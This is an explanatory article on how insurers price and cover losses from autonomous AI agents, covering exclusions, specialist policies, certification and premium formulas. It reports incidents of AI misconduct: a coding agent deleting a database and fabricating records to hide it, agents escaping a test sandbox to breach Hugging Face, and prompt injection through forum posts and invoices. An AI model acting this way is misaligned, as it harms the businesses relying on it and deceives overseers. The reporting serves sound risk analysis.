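# How insurers price the risk of autonomous AI systems, and whether they would require logging

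## What is insurance, and why are autonomous AI systems hard to insure?

Insurance is a contract in which an insurer agrees to pay for certain losses of a policyholder in return for a fee, called the premium. Businesses buy it to cover losses from fire, theft, lawsuits and computer crime. In the past few years, many businesses have begun using AI systems that issue refunds, change software or place orders with little human review, and some of these systems have had expensive failures. Insurers are now working out whether to cover such losses, what to charge, and what to require of customers, which might include a record of everything the AI system did.

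### How a commercial policy works

Insurance works by pooling risk. Suppose that 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance of losing $500,000 in a given year. A single firm either loses nothing or loses enough that it might have to close. Across all 1,000 firms, about ten losses will occur, and in roughly three years out of four the number will be between seven and thirteen. Each policy's expected loss is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size, which here is 1% of $500,000, or $5,000. The insurer has to charge more than that because it also pays staff, investigates claims and holds capital against bad years. It tracks its results with the loss ratio, which is claims paid as a share of premiums earned.

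Underwriting is deciding whether to insure an applicant, on what terms and at what price. The terms can include a deductible, which is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays first, and a limit, which is the most that the insurer will pay. With a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, the insurer pays $250,000 of a $300,000 loss and $1 million of a $5 million loss, and the policyholder bears the rest. The limit usually applies to the total of a year's claims. An exclusion is a kind of loss that the policy doesn't cover. Policies also carry conditions, which NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance Terms*, a reference from the association of American state insurance regulators, defines as requirements that the policyholder must uphold to qualify for payment. For example, a policy may require the policyholder to keep sprinklers working. A requirement to keep records of an AI system would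 work the same way.

Insurers buy insurance too, from reinsurers. A reinsurer takes on part of an insurer's risk, either across a whole class of policies or on one large policy, so that a single very bad year does not bankrupt the insurer.

Commercial policies also differ in whose loss they cover. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own loss. Liability cover pays when the policyholder has harmed somebody else, and it normally includes the cost of defending the lawsuit. If a retailer's AI system wipes the retailer's stock records, the cost of rebuilding them is a first-party loss. If the same system sends customers' addresses to strangers and the customers sue, that is a liability loss, and a single failure can easily cause both kinds.

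### AI agents, and who answers for them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes an instruction in ordinary language, plans how to carry it out, and acts through software tools with little or no human review. Companies that build agents usually start from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The business that uses the agent is called the deployer. For example, a bank might buy a customer-service agent from a software firm that pays to use a developer's foundation model. A failure can begin with the bank, the software firm or the model developer.

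What an agent is permitted to do matters more to an insurer than what its maker calls it. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, ranks systems by autonomy: assistants that only produce text, copilots that prepare actions for a person to approve, agents that act alone, groups of agents that delegate to one another, and agents that control machinery or buildings. Zhu's main distinction is between information risk, where people may rely on the system's output, and action risk, where the system itself can cause the loss. The same model is a modest risk as a drafting aid and a much larger one inside a payment system, so the degree of autonomy ought to be one of the main inputs to the price. Public loss data on agents is scarce, so this argument rests on how the systems work, but it seems hard to dispute.

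The actuary Li notes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction. They therefore cannot be sued, and the law attributes their actions to their owners. How liability is divided between deployer and supplier is less settled. In July 2024 a federal court in California let a discrimination case proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that the vendor as well as the employer could be directly liable. The court did not find anyone liable in that ruling.

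Settling such a dispute requires reconstructing what happened. An activity log is a time-stamped record of what an agent received, produced and did, including its calls to software tools and any human approvals. The part of the log that covers one task from start to finish is called a trace.

### How agents fail

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) sort agent failures into four kinds. The classification is useful, but their enthusiasm for a large AI insurance market calls for some caution because the lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and writes a certification standard.

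Unreliable output is the most familiar problem. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline to it. On Zhu's scale, that chatbot was hardly an agent because it only produced words. An agent with access to the payment system could also have sent the money to every customer who asked.

An agent may also pursue the wrong objective. A coding agent from the software company Replit was told to freeze all changes, but it deleted a production database and then fabricated about 4,000 records, which hid the damage. Liability policies commonly exclude deliberate harm by the policyholder. Trout and colleagues think that traditional policies don't adequately address whether this exclusion applies to an agent's deception if nobody at the company wanted it.

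Outsiders can manipulate agents, most distinctively through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read and obey. In early 2026, a security flaw in Moltbook, a discussion forum where AI agents post and humans only watch, showed how many agents such an attack could reach. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found an exposed database key that let anyone who held it edit the posts that agents were reading and acting on. According to Li, an attacker could have changed the instructions reaching thousands of agents, whose owners had no connection with one another.

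Finally, agents that each work tolerably well alone can fail in combination. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it to be fake. Neither then checked independently, and they agreed with each other and became overconfident about the safety of the system they oversaw. The experiment gives insurers a reason to worry, but no loss figure to use, because nobody lost money.

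### Which policy would pay

A large business typically holds several policies, each from a different line of business, which is a class of cover with its own wording and underwriters. An AI loss could fall under at least five of these lines. The cyber example below is Li's. The coding, diagnostic and boardroom examples build on *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a study from the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers.

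| Line of business | What it mainly covers | An AI loss that might fall under it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Data breaches, ransomware, network outages and the cost of responding | An agent leaks login credentials while calling an outside service and exposes internal documents |
| Technology errors and omissions (tech E&O) | Customers' claims that a technology product or service was faulty | A software firm's coding agent writes a security flaw into a client's system |
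| General liability | Injury to outsiders, or damage to their property, from the business's operations | An agent that manages a building turns off the stairwell lights and a visitor falls |
| Product liability | Harm from defects in products that the business sells | An AI diagnostic product misses a disease and the patient goes untreated |
| Directors and officers (D&O) | Claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it | Shareholders sue directors who adopted AI agents without overseeing them |

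Real losses can fall between these types of policy. Zhu stresses that an agent can cause a serious loss without any security breach. For example, a fraudster could hide instructions in an invoice, and a company's purchasing agent could obey them and pay him. The cyber insurer may object because nobody broke into the network. Tech E&O covers harm to customers, but here the company is the victim. Stolen money often requires a separate crime policy, whose wording may predate AI agents. If a policy neither names nor excludes AI losses, any cover it gives is called silent coverage, and the insurer may owe money for a risk it never priced. Under affirmative coverage, the policy names the AI losses it insures.

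### The tests of an insurable risk

The Society of Actuaries' *What is (re)Insurable?* says that, in practice, a risk is insurable if an insurer will cover it at a price the applicant will pay. Some insurers already sell cover for AI losses, so these losses are insurable by that measure. The older conceptual tests are more informative because they show where such cover is likely to be expensive, narrow or short-lived. O'Reilly's *Characteristics of an Ideally Insurable Risk*, a textbook extract, lists six: many exposures, accidental losses, determinable and measurable losses, no catastrophic losses, a calculable chance of loss and a feasible premium. Jia and colleagues apply nine criteria to generative AI and find all the major problems among the actuarial ones, which concern the pattern and size of losses and what the insurer can know about them. They acknowledge that their scoring is subjective.

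Insurers need many similar exposures, and AI systems provide many exposures that differ widely. In a 2025 McKinsey survey that Jia and colleagues cite, 71% of respondents said that their organisations used generative AI in at least one business function. But a coding agent that can corrupt a company's own software has little in common with a voice agent that gives customers financial advice. Even two voice agents in the same trade can differ greatly if only one has output filters and a human supervisor. Trout and colleagues treat agents as a single category for much of their analysis, by analogy with electricity, which also created different hazards in factories and kitchens. The analogy may justify shared standards and data, but it does not justify charging the same price to insure every agent.

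The frequency and cost of AI incidents are both hard to measure. AIUC's own analysis, presented by Trout and colleagues, compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI usage. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index rose almost fourfold and the usage index about nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80%. This is limited evidence of lower risk for insurers because, as AIUC acknowledges, the index combines press reports, lawsuits, account bans and content-moderation figures, has only three annual points, and takes most of its usage data from consumers rather than businesses running agents. The index also leaves out the size of losses. AIUC believes the largest losses are growing, and contrasts the invented refund policy with recent wrongful-death suits against AI companies. Fewer but far larger claims can be harder to insure than a steady stream of small ones.

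A more basic measurement problem is establishing what happened. Li describes how OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer, deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. Reconstructing exactly what the agent had done and why was not straightforward. There was little record of its actions, and rerunning the task may not reveal what happened because agents do not behave identically each time. Li considers these two facts the defining challenge for underwriting. An insurer that cannot tell why a loss occurred will struggle to decide whether the policy covers it, let alone estimate how often to expect another.

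Agents probably fail the independence test most clearly. Three foundation model providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to a figure from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Trout and colleagues cite. Employees fall for fraud too, but no supplier can change how all of them behave at once. If one faulty model update struck all thousand firms in the earlier example, losses would total $500 million instead of the usual $5 million or so. This is accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces claims from many policyholders at the same time.

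That possibility affects the price. Two groups of policies can have the same expected loss, but the insurer must hold much more capital for the one whose losses vary more, and its customers pay for that capital. Jia and colleagues report a survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in the six largest markets. More than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% on top of their current insurance costs for generative AI cover, but among the smallest firms fewer than 40% said so. Jia and colleagues call the overall willingness surprisingly high and advise caution. Respondents could say yes without spending any money or accepting the low coverage limits that insurers tend to offer on a risk they do not understand.

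The pace of change makes each of these tests harder to pass. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase over the year that a commercial policy usually runs. Task length measures capability, not danger, but longer tasks tend to leave more steps between human checks. During the same year, the deployer may give the agent new tools, or the provider may replace the underlying model. The insurer may then be covering a different system from the one its underwriter approved, and the year's claims may involve a product that no longer exists. Trout and colleagues do see a compensating advantage. They estimate that the cycle of building a system, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months for agents, compared with ten years for cars, so insurers could also learn faster,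 provided that they can see what went wrong.

### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Moral hazard is the tendency of insured parties to take less care because someone else pays for their losses. For example, a retailer might have staff approve every refund over $1,000 that its AI agent proposes. These approvals are slow and cost wages. Once the retailer is insured against wrongful refunds, it can save money by dropping the approvals, while the insurer bears most of the extra losses. A deductible helps because the retailer still pays the first part of each loss, but the retailer has less incentive to take care than it would without insurance.

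Adverse selection begins earlier, when customers decide whether to buy. Riskier customers tend to seek cover when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. Suppose half the firms running financial-advice agents supervise them well and have an expected loss of $2,000 a year, while the other half do not and have an expected loss of $8,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart might charge every firm $5,000 plus expenses. This is a bad deal for the careful firms, so they don't buy. The insurer is left with customers whose expected loss is $8,000 each, and if it raises the price, the safest of them leave too.

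There is some evidence that this could happen in AI insurance. In the survey by Jia and colleagues, firms that used generative AI most often, or had already suffered severe failures with it, showed more demand for insurance. But a firm that has had an accident may simply have learned what accidents cost, and a survey of intentions cannot show whether that explains the demand. Insurers do appear to know little about their customers' practices. Trout and colleagues compare a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately with another in which only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. "Adequate" is a lower bar than "mature", and underwriters may have picked better-run customers, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many underwriters are guessing.

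Insurers can remedy both problems with information. Jia and colleagues suggest that policies include model audits, outside certification, reporting duties or limits on use. All of these burden the policyholder, and most require the insurer to examine how the agent runs, which an application form cannot show.

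## What do insurers cover, exclude and charge for now?

The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under policies that never mention AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, which carried a Wall Street Journal story of October 2026. Insurers are now excluding AI from their existing policies and also explicitly covering AI losses and charging for them, but the exclusions are spreading faster than the explicit cover.

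### The trouble with silent coverage

An insurer that based a firm's premium on the record of its human employees may now be covering an AI agent's mistakes at the same price. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* points out that a chatbot's bad answer may reach thousands of customers, while an employee's bad email reaches one.

Trout and colleagues note that AI claims are spread across cyber, professional, general liability and D&O policies, so insurers can't easily add them up or see which industries they come from. No single team sees enough of these claims to become good at handling them. Policyholders may not learn whether they are covered until they are disputing a loss with their insurer.

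Insurers responded to computer crime in a similar way. Older policies did not mention hacking, and insurers eventually added exclusions and sold separate cyber policies. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, expects insurers to do the same with AI, but more quickly and with less agreement. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that in 2025 some insurers and brokers told the risk specialist Erin Kenneally that cyber policies covered everything, while others quietly admitted to a great deal of unpriced risk. Kenneally runs a start-up, DLTASKOP, that aims to give underwriters evidence for pricing AI, so she stands to gain if they think they lack it.

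### The new exclusions

American insurers write much of their general liability coverage on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. Insurers asked Verisk for a way to deal with generative AI, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, and in January 2026 ISO introduced three optional endorsements, which are additions that change a policy's terms. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces their wording. The table compares them with an exclusion that the insurer W. R. Berkley wrote for its own policies. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* and the law blog Policyholder Pulse describe that exclusion.

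| Exclusion | Policies it changes | What it removes | What counts as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI | A machine-learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text, images, audio, video or code |
| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI | Same definition |
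| ISO CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations, meaning harm from goods sold or jobs finished | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI | Same definition |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | D&O, errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability, which covers people who manage benefit plans | Claims arising from any use, deployment or development of AI, statements about AI, breaches of AI law, or demands to investigate AI risks | Any machine-based system that makes inferences in pursuit of explicit or implicit objectives |

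Personal and advertising injury is a category of harms that includes defamation. *The coverage gap*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI summary in its search results invented a lawsuit against the company by the state attorney general. Either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would remove a business's general liability cover for a defamation claim like this. If the business's building-management agent turned off the stairwell lights and a visitor fell, only CG 40 47 would remove the cover.

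ISO's definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was doing when the loss occurred. The agent in the stairwell wrote nothing, but it runs on a model that can write, so an insurer could plausibly apply the exclusion. Trout and colleagues find the definition workable for excluding AI but object that it groups simple content generators with agents that act over long periods. A Verisk spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company is weighing further optional exclusions, including one for agentic AI.

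The words "arising out of" may matter even more than the definition. If a builder uses AI for only one estimate on a job and that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply to that claim, a researcher at the insurance seller Trades Coverage told Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* similarly warns that the CG 40 47 exclusion may apply when AI is only one contributing factor, and even when the AI belonged to a vendor or consultant.

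Berkley's exclusion is much broader than any of the ISO forms. It applies to AI that generates no content, such as software that scores transactions for fraud, and to the use of AI "by any person or entity", not just the policyholder. Read literally, it could remove an accounting firm's cover for a negligence claim because its staff had relied on a supplier's fraud-detection software. It also excludes claims over a company's statements about AI. If shareholders sued directors for exaggerating how good the company's AI is, the D&O policy would not pay, even if no AI system had failed.

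For a business whose agents handle money or data, exclusions like Berkley's probably matter more than exclusions from general liability policies. General liability policies would seldom have covered an agent that paid the wrong supplier, but a client would normally seek compensation under an errors and omissions policy after an agent gave bad advice or botched a piece of work.

### How many policies contain them?

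American state regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed, according to Trout and colleagues. Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, with at least one in every state except Minnesota. Of these, 2,369, or 58%, were already in force. The two percentages are compatible because an approved form may not have taken effect yet, and a single form can produce a separate record in each state where an insurer files it.

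Neither figure shows how many customers have lost cover. Kenneally cautions that an insurer can file an exclusion and never put it into a policy. AIG's spokesman, for example, told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, and AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to implement its generative AI exclusions, according to aicentral. However, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) cites Alana McMullin, an insurance-disputes lawyer, who thinks that insurers are filing because they will soon use the forms. George Lewin-Smith of the AI insurer Testudo predicted in 2025 that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. He has a commercial interest in that prediction because he sells the replacement cover, and AIG's position suggests that he was too confident.

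The Trades Coverage figures also cover only admitted insurers, which are licensed in a state and file their policy forms there. Businesses with unusual risks often buy from non-admitted insurers, some of which were excluding AI before ISO's forms took effect. An insurer can also narrow cover without a conspicuous exclusion, for example by changing a definition in the main policy. Fenwick warns that customers may notice such changes only when they make a claim.

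Large buyers have some power to resist AI exclusions. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who heads the brokerage arm of Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would lead to more disputes. Marsh will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insists on an exclusion. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, also argued against a broad exclusion and called for a more nuanced approach. Marsh's opposition is unsurprising because it negotiates for buyers, but its ability to move many large accounts constrains insurers. A small building firm has no such leverage and may not find replacement cover. Trades Coverage found no standalone policy from an admitted insurer that would restore the cover contractors lose through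 the exclusions. By contrast, businesses could already buy cyber insurance when ISO removed cyber risks from general liability policies.

### Policies that cover AI by name

Insurers sell affirmative coverage either as an endorsement to an existing policy or as a separate policy. The separate policies vary considerably in what they pay for and who qualifies.

Armilla, a specialist that issues policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, raised its limit to $25 million per organisation in January 2026. Armilla AI (2026) describes the policy as "all risks" and lists claims over invented or inaccurate output, an agent's wrong decisions or misuse of tools, leaked data, and damage to other people's property. The policy also covers the cost of defending investigations under AI laws. According to Newsmax, Armilla tests an applicant's models before offering cover and avoids medical diagnosis and mental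 health applications altogether. Errors in these fields can kill people, so some of the businesses that most need cover cannot get it from Armilla.

Munich Re, a German insurer and reinsurer, covers errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million. It insures both companies that design models and companies that use them. Michael von Gablenz, its head of AI insurance, says that no technical fix can fully remove the risk of errors because AI systems are statistical models. The remaining risk is reasonable to insure, provided that different customers' errors do not all happen at the same time.

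When Testudo announced its Lloyd's-backed policy in 2025, it planned to insure businesses that use other companies' generative AI, but not those that develop, sell or customise such systems. It reasoned that technology errors and omissions policies already covered those firms, although Fenwick reports that some insurers in that line are now declining to cover AI-generated output. Testudo also promised customers no invasive audits. Its policy is claims-made, meaning it pays for claims that arrive while the policy is in force, even if the AI's mistake was earlier. Covered claims include financial loss, defamation, copyright infringement, injury and disclosure of protected data.

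Armilla and Testudo mainly offer liability cover, which would do little for a company whose coding agent deletes the company's database. Cowbell, which insures small and medium-sized businesses, has announced a policy for American firms that covers both first-party losses and liability. It goes on sale on January 1, 2027. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the policy pays after an "AI Incident", which can be an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, exposing data or producing unsafe output. The firm can then claim for misdirected payments, the cost of correcting the output, or excessive usage charges run up by an agent. This trigger fits agents much better than one based on a security breach, but to apply it, the firm and Cowbell would have to agree on what the agent had authority to do.

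Endorsements to other policies are usually narrower. Some cyber insurers have confirmed that they cover fraud committed with deepfakes, convincing fake recordings or videos of real people. The broker Founder Shield includes AI malfunctions in professional services policies and, for an extra charge, can extend the policies to cover mishaps such as an agent ordering too much stock. Fenwick cautions that an endorsement listing particular AI events can reduce a customer's cover, because the insurer may treat anything not listed as uninsured.

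These limits are all small for large companies. The $110 million that Wolf River wants from Google is more than twice Munich Re's maximum, and Trout and colleagues estimate that the biggest corporate deployments will require limits ten to a hundred times those now on sale. Lewin-Smith says the leading AI developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Kenneally finds that the specialist products mostly suit frequent, limited losses, not the smaller group of incidents that involve deaths or simultaneous failures at many companies.

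Prices are harder to establish than limits, since insurers quote for each customer individually. Trout and colleagues call the current products expensive. Fenwick reports that some insurers are raising premiums or asking more questions where AI is involved. Forecasts of total spending help little because they differ so widely. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, has predicted a $500 billion market for AI agent insurance by 2030, whereas the consultancy Deloitte projects at most $4.8 billion in AI insurance premiums by 2032. The whole cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025. Kvist's forecast would require a product that barely exists to grow to more than thirty times the size of that market in about four years, so there seems little reason to plan on it.

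### AIUC writes the test, marks it and sells the insurance

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of Anthropic, where Kvist had previously worked. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes the three parts of its business. AIUC writes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. It has testers check agents against the standard by trying to make them leak data, invent facts or act dangerously. It also offers insurance, so a company whose sales agent exposed customers' details could claim for the damage. The price depends on how safe the agent appears, which Kvist compares to the discount a driver gets for having airbags.

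AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, which gives an insurer far more information than an annual questionnaire does. But AIUC also has a financial interest in every stage of the process. As Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about earlier certification schemes, explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC writes the framework, runs the technical evaluations, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Outside auditors collect evidence and write reports, but AIUC accredits them and the company seeking certification chooses which one to hire.

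Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and an agency that was too strict risked losing business to a more lenient rival, so ratings became inflated. A certifier of AI agents has a similar incentive to be lenient, because a company that fails the test has less reason to come back and won't buy the insurance.

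AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to certify strictly, because AIUC would itself bear losses on agents it has certified. Rating agencies, by contrast, did not have to pay when a highly rated bond defaulted. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. It works with partner insurers and has backing from the Lloyd's market, and if those partners pay most of the claims, AIUC could profit from fees for lenient certificates, though its partners might eventually leave. The founders' argument also doesn't apply when a company gets the certificate but buys its insurance elsewhere, or buys none.

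Zeltser points out another weakness: AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company seeking certification decides which of its agents to submit, with which tools and data. He advises buyers to check exactly what the audit covered. Underwriters should do the same, because a certificate for a company's customer-service agent is no evidence about its purchasing agent. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers reward customers for adopting robust standards, which may well be good advice but would also bring business to the lead author's employer.

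### The Hugging Face breach as an insurance claim

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face said it had contained the breach. No damage was reported, so the case is mostly useful for asking who would have paid if there had been any. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, discusses this question. Stewarts represents companies in disputes and writes from the policyholder's side.

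The victim is more likely to be covered. A typical cyber policy pays after unauthorised access to the policyholder's systems, whether by a person or by software. Cyber insurers now widely exclude state-sponsored attacks, but they have not widely adopted AI exclusions that would apply here. A company in Hugging Face's place could therefore expect its insurer to pay for the investigation, data restoration and lost income, subject to the usual deductible and limit. The policy might also cover lawsuits by its customers.

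That insurer could try to recover its money from the agents' operator, whose cover is far less certain. The operator's cyber policy mainly protects the operator's own systems, and the damage would be to someone else's. Some policies also cover a "system failure", but Stewarts thinks an agent that acted outside the operator's systems may be difficult to fit into that definition. An agent doing what it was technically able to do may not count as a failure.

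Errors and omissions cover requires a wrongful act by the operator, so the claimant would have to show that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to the breach, not just that the agent went rogue. An operator that took every sensible precaution may therefore have no covered loss under this policy, although it may also have no liability to pay. A victim with no contract with the operator might bring a claim that falls under general liability instead. Whether the insurer would pay depends on the legal basis of the claim and on whether the policy has an AI exclusion. Shareholders or regulators might also accuse the operator's directors of managing the risk badly. An ordinary D&O policy may cover that, but one with Berkley's wording would not.

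Insurers might also invoke the usual exclusion for deliberate harm. Stewarts argues that companies should reject this, because intent is a state of a human mind and nobody at the operator wanted the attack. The argument seems right if the agent's behaviour surprised everyone, but it is weaker if staff had seen similar behaviour before and let the agent continue. Stewarts expects such disputes to depend on the instructions people gave and how they supervised the system.

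The payout also depends on how many events the losses count as. Suppose an agent breaks into twenty companies and each claims $40,000 from the operator, whose policy has a $50,000 deductible per event. The insurer pays nothing if these are twenty events, because each claim is below the deductible, but it pays $750,000 if they are one event, because the deductible is subtracted only once from the $800,000 total. With very large losses, the operator might prefer separate events, because each could have its own limit. Stewarts notes that thousands of actions by agents might count as one event, several attacks, or a series with a single cause, and that this classification could make the cover very valuable or worthless.

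### How cyber insurers are revising their policies

The breach, along with similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, led cyber insurers to review their policy wording. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026), which includes interviews with executives at several insurers, reports that cyber insurers have so far mostly explained how existing terms apply to AI and have not copied the exclusions in general liability policies. Ryan Kratz, head of North American cyber insurance at MSIG USA, said insurers would have to keep reviewing their language as AI learns to find weaknesses and attack on its own. QBE says its cyber policies still cover losses if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, and it has been improving its cover for particular AI risks. Beazley says customers want AI risks included in a broad cyber policy, and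 that it is developing new cover as such risks emerge.

QBE's position does not settle whether insurers cover the losses that Zhu stresses, in which no security breach occurs. For example, a company might give an agent access to its network to repair security flaws, and the agent might exploit one of them, move through the network and expose confidential data. Karthik Ramakrishnan, Armilla's chief executive, considers cases like this the hard ones for cyber policies, though he has a commercial interest because his company sells an alternative.

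Some insurers are discussing targeted exclusions. One would exclude losses that a single AI model causes at many organisations. Another would apply when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision, which an insurer might say is not a cyber event. If cyber insurers adopt the second, businesses would have to find cover for their agents' bad decisions in errors and omissions policies, where some insurers are also reducing cover, or in the small specialist market.

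Cyber insurers that do cover these losses cannot rely on their usual safety requirements to prevent them. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and found that standard cyber precautions would not have helped in 329 (92%) and would have helped only partly in the other 28. She classified the incidents herself, the sample leaves out incidents that never became public, and many of those included did not involve agents. Still, the reason for the result is sound. Software updates close known security holes, and a second login step helps confirm who is using an account, but neither can establish whether an agent with valid access was authorised to make a particular decision.

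## How is a premium set when there are few past claims?

Insurers usually set a premium from the past claims of similar customers. AI agents have produced few claims, and many of the agents behind those claims have since changed. The main proposed alternative is to test each agent and base the premium on the results.

### From expected loss to premium

Insurers have plenty of claims data for some risks, such as delivery vans. Suppose a firm wants a year's liability cover for 40 vans. The insurer's records show that similar vans cause one claim for every 20 van-years on the road, a frequency of 0.05 claims per van-year. The average cost of a claim, called the severity, is $12,000. The exposure, or the amount of risky activity the policy covers, is 40 van-years. Multiplying the three gives an expected loss of 0.05 × $12,000 × 40, or $24,000.

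The insurer then adds its other costs. The figures below are invented but not unusual.

| Component | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected loss | $24,000 |
| Claims handling and fixed office costs | $3,000 |
| Margin for uncertainty | $2,400 |
| Cost of capital | $1,600 |
| Subtotal | $31,000 |
| Premium, if commission and tax take 20% of it | $38,750 |

If the insurer holds $20,000 of capital for this policy, and its investors want 8% a year more than that money earns in safe bonds, the policy has to bring in another $1,600. Commission and tax take 20% of the premium, so the insurer divides the $31,000 it needs for everything else by 0.8, which gives a premium of $38,750. At that premium, it expects a loss ratio of about 62%.

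The margin for uncertainty covers the chance that the insurer has misjudged the frequency or severity of claims. Good and bad luck roughly cancel out across thousands of policies, but this kind of error does not. If the true frequency is 0.10 instead of 0.05, the expected loss on this policy is $48,000, which is more than the whole premium. The insurer would also expect to lose money on every similar policy, so selling more of them would increase its losses. Decades of claims keep such errors small for vans, but for AI agents the margin could easily be the largest part of the price.

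### How much a customer's own record counts

Now suppose the firm has run its vans for 100 van-years and had two claims. Its own frequency is 0.02, well below the average of 0.05. It may be unusually careful, or it may have been lucky. Actuaries deal with this through credibility weighting, which blends the customer's own record with the wider average:

Estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × wider average, where Z = n / (n + k)

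Here n is the amount of experience the customer has, and k is the amount at which its own record would count for half of the estimate. If k is 300 van-years, the firm's 100 van-years give a Z of 0.25. The blended frequency is 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.05, or 0.0425, and the expected loss falls from $24,000 to $20,400. A firm with 2,700 van-years would have a Z of 0.9, so its own record would count for 90% of the estimate.

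*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) sets out the standard version of the method, in which k is the random variation in a typical customer's results divided by the variation in true risk between customers. Noisy results make k high, so the insurer should be slow to trust a short record. Even a short record is informative when customers' true risks differ a lot, because k is then low.

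A customer with no history has an n of zero, so Z is zero and the insurer charges the average. That works for a new delivery firm because the average for vans is reliable, but it works badly for a new AI agent because there are few claims to average and they come from very different systems. The differences between agents suggest a low k, so an agent's own record should become useful fairly quickly. However, the formula assumes that the underlying risk stays the same while the record builds up, which it won't if the deployer changes the foundation model.

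### A formula for AI agents

Trout and colleagues propose the following schematic formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give an expected loss, as they did for the vans, and the other three adjust it. The denominator works like the division by 0.8, but allows only for profit. An insurer would also have to include its expenses and cost of capital, which could be large relative to the premium if a small policy requires a lot of technical testing.

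"Probability" means how often the agent fails per unit of use. Trout and colleagues would estimate it with performance evaluations, which run the agent on tasks like those it will handle in practice and count its failures. One advantage is that these tests measure a particular system, while an industry average hides how much agents built on the same foundation model differ. They also measure the current agent rather than the past agents covered by claims data.

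One way to estimate severity is to use the cost of comparable human mistakes. If a chatbot reproduces copyrighted text, the legal exposure is much the same as if an employee had done it, and insurers have long experience with claims over data breaches, bad financial advice and defamation. AI incident data is currently less helpful because, as far as Trout and colleagues know, public databases rarely if ever record exact costs. The human comparison gives a reasonable estimate of the cost of one mistake, but not of a mistake that an agent keeps repeating.

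The other source for severity is red teaming, in which testers attack the agent to find the worst things they can make it do, such as leaking customer data or making an unauthorised payment. The results are hard to use in the formula. If testers persuade an agent to pay out $5,000, the insurer learns that such a loss is possible, but not how often it will happen or what the average loss will be. Red teaming therefore seems better suited to setting the policy's limit and deciding how much capital to hold than to estimating average severity.

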